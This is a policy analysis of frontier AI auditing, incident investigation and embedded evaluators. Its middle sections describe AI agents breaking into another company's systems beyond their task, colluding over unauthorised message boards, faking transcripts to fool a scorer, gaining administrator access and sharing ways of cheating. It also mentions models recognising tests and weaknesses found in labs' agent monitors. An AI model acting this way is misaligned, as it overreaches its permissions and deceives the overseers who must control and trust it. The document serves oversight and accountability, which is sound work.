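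The trade-off between access and transcripts also depends on how good the audit has to be. An auditor of Mistral who needed a score of about 0.95 could get it from one hidden layer and 1,000 transcripts. With word probabilities alone, the score never rose above 0.883. By 3,000 transcripts the probe had seen every statement available for training, so more transcripts might have helped, especially on new subjects.

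These exchange rates hold only for the kind of lie the probe was trained to detect. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three other kinds, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, deliberately picked a wrong answer for such a user, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the deliberately wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the familiar lies tended to make probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds.

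Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be missing when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor of a frontier model doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the 0.67 score is probably more relevant.

The lie task also makes auditors without inside access look weaker than they are. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in each reply, not their order, and the lies were about easily checked facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. A person with an encyclopedia could catch nearly all of them from the text alone. Inside access should matter more for lies about things nobody can look up, such as a model's own aims, but the probes were much less reliable on unfamiliar lies of any kind.

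The other two tasks used artificial data and tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than a frontier model. All three audits were simulations in which the researchers knew the right answers, and none tested access to training data or weights. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might achieve more with the same resources. The exact exchange rates therefore shouldn't go into a regulation. But the experiments do support setting both the level of access and the number of queries separately for each audit question.

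### How far an audit relies on the company's word

Charnock's levels describe what an evaluator can see, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit deserves. That confidence depends largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust. An evaluator with access to all of a model's weights might still have to trust the developer to give customers the same model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly in the 20 working days before its release.

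At the first level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. For example, OpenAI told METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This was useful, but METR had to rely on the company it was examining. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. It was the highest level that audits had reached by January 2026.

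AAL-2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine more of the company, because a model can cause harm internally before any customer uses it. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Embedded evaluators may be able to reach it because they can compare managers' statements with internal records.

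At the two highest levels, which are not yet feasible, auditors make even fewer assumptions and examine all relevant systems and procedures. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to try out the necessary methods with auditors. To rule out deception, as AAL-4 requires, an auditor would presumably need some way to prove that the model under examination is the one in use and that the records are complete, since access to documents can't prove that none were removed.

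A high level wouldn't keep an audit up to date either. Developers change their models and the software around them so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

### The security objection and graded access

Developers' main objection to deep access is that it creates new ways to lose control of a valuable and dangerous product. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, list seven risks:

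- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops that informed it, so the list may reflect companies' worries more than evaluators' needs. But the risks on it are real. One is stolen login details, and attackers stole a key from METR in March.

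Charnock and colleagues describe how some of these risks grow with deeper access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and other details of its design. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. These risks can remain even when everyone has signed a confidentiality agreement.

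The usual way to manage the risks of inside access is to divide access into levels and match the protections to the risk. Hurel and colleagues distinguish six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and rate the severity of each risk for each type. They assign protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. An evaluator should get only the access the task requires, for only as long as the task takes.

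Charnock and colleagues give practical examples of secure access. An evaluator can analyse activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record every file the evaluator opens. The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room on the developer's premises. GovAI argues that embedded evaluators can get deeper access under stronger security.

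Such measures take up the time of staff who may have little experience with them. Some technical alternatives aren't ready for wide use. Secure enclaves, for example, let someone analyse data without seeing all of it, but they still require every party to be online at the same time. A small developer could reasonably say that it can't support several deep audits at once, though the argument is less convincing from a company with thousands of employees.

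The security risks don't justify refusing all inside access. Even paying customers can learn some of a model's secrets from its answers, and developers accept that risk to sell the model. The lie experiments suggest that a developer could sometimes provide most of the benefit by sharing one hidden layer. One layer wouldn't have been enough in the manipulation task, where the layer closest to the input also helped, so an evaluator should be able to ask for more access and explain why.

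### What a clean result is worth

By September 2026, leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure the results are useful. The distinction in the title is fair, because finding no fault is good evidence only if the auditor's method would probably have found one that existed.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The auditor's method finds such behaviours 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

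(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 0.095

or roughly 10%. The audit has halved the suspicion, which is worth something, but a developer could not honestly present the result as proof that the model is safe. With chat alone, at 35.5%, the remaining chance would be about 14%.

Real faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, so no auditor can know what share of a frontier model's faults an audit finds. But Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so evaluators could test their methods on those models before auditing a developer's model. They could then publish how many planted faults they missed alongside their audit findings.

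## Who investigates when an AI system causes an incident?

A fault that an audit misses may first show up in an incident. No US agency is responsible for finding out why an AI system caused an incident, so the developer largely decides who investigates, what they see and what they publish. The biggest test of this arrangement so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems.

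OpenAI investigated the breach itself and also invited outsiders to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, along with an unusually full account of the terms they worked under.

### Three investigators and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for METR under contract, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days on its premises. Their first two drafts raised questions about the data, and after each one OpenAI invited them back for two more days.

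The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators. Six were close equivalents of questions METR had proposed in an earlier post: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, because the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets.

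The arrangement was generous with some of the six things a diagnosis needs and very restrictive with others:

| Needed for a diagnosis | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The system itself | No access to the main model; access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged |
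| Tools | AI agents to read the records, with about $400,000 of free model use |
| Documentation of normal behaviour | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Skilled people and time | Three people for six days |
| Freedom to report | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms, and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

METR took no fee. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, which alone cost about as much as one of the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. It also raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

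### What they could not ask

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator rights over an internal software store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The transcripts supported the July 13 date, but checking the June 26 date was out of scope. The investigators could not examine events before or after this period, although OpenAI had already said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising its own systems after July 13.

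The agreement also excluded several subjects:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs

The exclusion of training from the investigation was the most serious limit on diagnosis. The transcripts showed that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help other agents to cheat, even though they recognised it was outside their task. This partly explains their decision, but not why the model had learned to reason that way. Training records can reveal such causes, and OpenAI had used its own to find the cause of ChatGPT's goblins. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that OpenAI had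 trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain a good deal, but the investigators were not allowed to pursue it.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so that even its own researchers could no longer use it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company. But it meant that the investigators couldn't repeat a scenario with one detail changed, as the Ford technician did when he wiggled one connector after another. OpenAI presumably still has the encrypted copy, and an investigator with legal powers could ask to run it under secure conditions.

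### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. In the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They estimate they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board, but some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

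Unlike a car, which doesn't edit its own event data recorder, the agents had tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command while it ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator control over the computers that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

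Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even a one-million-token transcript is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading 1,300 transcripts of that length for eight hours a day would need more than seven years.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description,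 the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model to read the transcripts would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process confidential material.

### Was the investigation independent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and supplied more data when they asked. Its researchers answered questions during a very busy period. OpenAI could have stopped after the first two days if it had wanted only a favourable quotation.

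To their credit, the investigators also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without that concern.

The investigators' main protection against censorship was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The 30-quotation limit did less damage. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and the public version includes marked paraphrases of some of them.

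Members of Congress criticised the limits on outside investigation. Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for public release, and criticised the narrow scope. Senator Blumenthal (2026) was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. According to CyberScoop, Senator Josh Hawley complained that the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it, and demanded internal communications from OpenAI by October 1. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

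Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects intellectual property as an excuse for withholding access, because outside reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets. The comparison is a good argument for a legal duty to give access, but it is less useful as a criticism of what OpenAI did voluntarily, since reviewers in those industries usually work under laws that protect the secrets they see.

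The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 700 of its agents had joined an attack on another company, and the investigators concluded that the agents knew it was unethical. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have dictated the findings, but it had a great deal of control over which questions the investigators asked. A second incident soon showed why that control mattered.

In late August, two researchers searching the open web for signs of unauthorised AI activity found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The Next Web reports that they and others traced the edits to OpenAI agents, which had used the site in May to share ways of cheating on tasks. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks, but Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company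 confirmed it only after Reuters published the story on September 4. Wijk and colleagues had mentioned hearing from OpenAI researchers that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, but they had agreed not to investigate certain questions, including whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It drew partly on the outsiders' work, but they did not see it beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims. Both reports cover the attack itself, but OpenAI's also covers its planned repairs and the days after July 13, and nobody outside the company has tested those parts. A reader could easily take one report as confirmation of the other.

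The most worrying part of the incident may have been the period between July 13 and 19, when agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Platformer. Platformer calls OpenAI's discussion of this access minimal. An attacker with administrator rights can often change logs and permissions, so an outside check would have been especially useful here. As with Tesla's crash data, the public has to trust that the company looked in the right places and reported what it found.

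### Which incidents a developer must report

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state since January 2026. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
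- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four categories but sets a much shorter deadline.

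| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No |
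| Anonymised annual summary | From 2027 | From 2028 |

Nobody died or was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The first three categories clearly don't apply, but the fourth is harder to rule out. Its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents did fake parts of their transcripts, although in the cases the investigators saw they meant to fool an automated scorer, not a person. A lawyer could argue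 over whether that counts as deceiving the developer and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his opinion 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of the tampering.

Legislators chose the high threshold deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This limit spares developers from reporting every odd thing a model does in testing, but it also excludes near misses, which can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA's threshold for reporting a minor driverless crash is far lower, at $1,000 of damage.

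Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and none of them triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's request for a stricter law on August 25. By then the company apparently knew about the German wiki and had not told the public. Its request may have been sincere, but its silence about the wiki is a good reason to tighten the law.

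Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't by itself show why an incident happened. Developers have to report the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, along with a "short and plain statement" of what happened. State officials who review the report could learn that an attack had taken place, but they would need transcripts and people able to interpret them to find out why.

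### Incident records and a standing investigator

METR wants developers to log every case in which an agent clearly acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and wants independent investigators to examine the most serious cases. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies. A shared log would show whether a fault recurs, as NHTSA's complaint database did when it let a Wisconsin trooper connect one Chevrolet crash with others. But if the log stays voluntary, companies can leave out the incidents they want to hide.

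Public records compiled from news coverage are a poor substitute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to summarise press articles. Its entry on these events, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), names the cloud company Modal among those breached. Wijk and colleagues later explained that the agents had got into a computing environment rented by one of Modal's customers, without compromising Modal itself. Counting breached companies from the monitor would therefore give the wrong total.

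Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, want Congress to create a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams, the body could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, would have staff able to examine the systems, and could work with outside specialists such as METR. Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general have taken an interest, but they argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

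Legal powers would have let investigators choose their own dates and questions and publish without asking OpenAI, but they would still have needed the skill to interpret the transcripts. The NTSB had legal powers in 2016 and still needed Tesla to decode a car's logs, so the proposal is right to include technical staff and outside help. Such a body could also pay for its own computing instead of accepting free model use from the company it was examining. An investigation of this size would require about $400,000 of computing, a modest expense for a federal agency.

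## Can evaluators working inside AI companies stay independent?

Embedded evaluators usually get more time and more material to examine than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. They have published some findings that their host companies probably did not welcome. But the companies choose the evaluators, limit their access and can remove evidence from their reports, so readers have to trust a good deal that they cannot check.

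### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*. But Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41 to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which Apollo also assessed, even greeted the evaluators in its written reasoning.

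More days of the same testing would not have solved that problem, because evaluators need to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. Before release, that means how it behaves in training and in the company's own use. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the model that will replace it, long before it reaches any customer.

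The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Testing a finished model could not have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the monitors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

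OpenAI has let some outsiders test early checkpoints as well as finished models since GPT-4. But a checkpoint doesn't include records of what the model did in training or what the company's staff used it for.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" at his company too, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

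The promises of access and of free publication conflict. A company lets employees see its secrets because they have agreed to keep them, and it can dismiss anyone who doesn't. An evaluator is supposed to see the same secrets and then tell the public what they imply. The more an evaluator sees, the more reason the company has to want control over the report.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to define what the promises should mean in an open letter on September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that was soon to sign an agreement with OpenAI. They set out five conditions:

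- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and developers neither own them nor do other significant business with them.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few purposes, such as security and intellectual property.
- Developers do not retaliate, for example through lawsuits, and funding continues even after an unflattering report.
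- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The last condition allows exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Some signatories work for organisations that would gain business or influence from such a system, but the conditions would also make their own work easier to check.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

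OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, also published their terms, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the other two assessments.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Some released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |
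| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, the model's answers in training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, without results on internal-only models |
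| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal activity | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, the largest such team whose size is public. They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Nobody could check the third claim from outside the company.

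Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. It has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire's job is different, because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it's closer to consulting than to an audit.

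### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which OpenAI chose to run, but judges that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord. If so, the Accord added a second, weaker commitment, because a company can meet it without giving evaluators the same access as an employee.

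The tightest restriction is on conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other.

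Evaluators who request documents by name are limited in which problems they can discover, because they have to know a document exists before they can ask for it. Dutch crash investigators had a similar problem with Tesla, since they could ask only for data they already knew existed. A complaint on Slack might reveal a problem that no document describes. OpenAI has a fair reason not to open everything, since employees' messages also contain private matters and secrets unrelated to safety, but it could let evaluators search selected channels under supervision.

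Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule prevents a careless remark from appearing in a report as the company's position. It also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report if Apollo can't find other evidence for it. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the warning.

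OpenAI answered the criticism by pointing out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce and OpenAI have an understanding that a fuller assessment with broader access will follow in early 2027, though the details are not settled.

Employees also have to feel free to speak. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. The researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which they deny. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

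Korbak has reason to be bitter, and a company may enforce its confidentiality rules. Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI employees who are now unsure whether they may tell METR something have good reason to stay silent.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of embedding evaluators in an AI company, because it has ended and METR has published the result. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If models can increasingly improve their successors, they may gain dangerous abilities faster than safety work can prepare for them.

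The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and saw data that developers normally keep private. The data included measurements from two stages of training, the computing power spent in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR's main public measurement was a score that Anthropic calculates by combining many standard tests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other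 developers' models are.

Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate did double and that guess is right, other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times its old level.

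Inside access affected the answer, because the scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models.

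This is good evidence that an evaluator can contradict the company it works inside, although Anthropic had some reason to welcome the finding. Rapid progress alarms people worried about safety, but it also attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A report that the company's monitoring was poor would be a better test of whether it tolerates unwelcome findings.

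### The evidence that readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could state those conclusions freely and list what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

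Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risk METR was studying. But such redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

The missing evidence matters more because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other specialists might have read it differently, but nobody else can repeat the analysis, as with Michael Barr's work on Toyota's code.

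Redactions have not always been this severe. METR (2025), a review of an earlier Anthropic report, found the company's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from cases noted in the report, none of the four had removed anything important to the conclusions. The pace of research may be harder to report on, because the evidence about risk is also evidence about how to build a better model.

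Anthropic also changed the scope of the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Nothing suggests that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic, but the episode shows that a company can remove a question from an evaluation after the work has begun.

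### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported on October 13, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for considerable control over what evaluators could publish while publicly promising them independence. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. The proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

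*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on Reuters' sources, that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, who are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports, saying it wants only to remove secret details and that evaluators may disclose any large cuts.

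Anthropic's exception for newcomers is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft. A right of approval lets it block accurate reports as well as mistaken ones.

The terms OpenAI agreed to in November are better than the positions Reuters described. Apollo says OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control and will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This means at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see the evidence withheld from the public.

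The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. Embedding is supposed to reveal problems in unreleased models, and Transluce will have access to at least one. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, Transluce can tell the committee but not the public.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This was one of the seven principles it announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use. The Forum's time limit matters for findings about how a model behaves, because a company could otherwise keep postponing publication until the model was out of date.

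### When the company picks its examiner

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which organisations examine them, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. The stated purpose of this approval is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds, but a company could stretch "confidentiality" to exclude a known critic.

Vehicle manufacturers chose their investigators too. General Motors hired Anton Valukas and Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel, and both reports damaged the companies that paid for them. But in both cases, government investigators with legal powers were examining the same events, so a whitewash would have been risky. AI evaluators usually work without a parallel government investigation of this kind.

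OpenAI's choices of evaluators in November were respectable, and picking METR again suggests that it was not looking for a lenient one. METR staff had helped write an unflattering report on OpenAI's agents in August, and a METR employee had helped find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

The Forum's main safeguard against selection is to have several evaluators who can disagree in public. OpenAI has four evaluators but has given each a different subject. Apollo and METR will both examine training, so they may be able to partly check each other. OpenAI has not assigned anyone else to repeat Transluce's review of the alignment tests.

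Banning whole organisations from working inside two developers at once would make selection worse, because few organisations can do this work. METR's team began at Anthropic on August 12, while colleagues were still completing their report on OpenAI's agents, so such a ban would have forced METR to turn one of the companies down. Applying the ban only to individuals would protect secrets almost as well. METR already uses six levels of confidentiality to limit how its staff share information with each other (METR, 2026).

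### When the company pays

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic. Both accept free computing from the companies they examine. METR used the computing from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. Free computing is less of a temptation than a fee, because an evaluator can't spend it on salaries.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying Faculty and that the same announcement acknowledged such work should not be funded this way. Faculty may do the job well, as paid financial auditors often do, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than an independently funded evaluator would. The Forum's condition on other business matters here too, but it would mean little unless it also covered Accenture.

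The Forum's letter rules out payments that depend on the findings, but not all fees, and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. METR has something close to that, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A smaller organisation without such backing may have to choose between taking the company's money and not doing the assessment.

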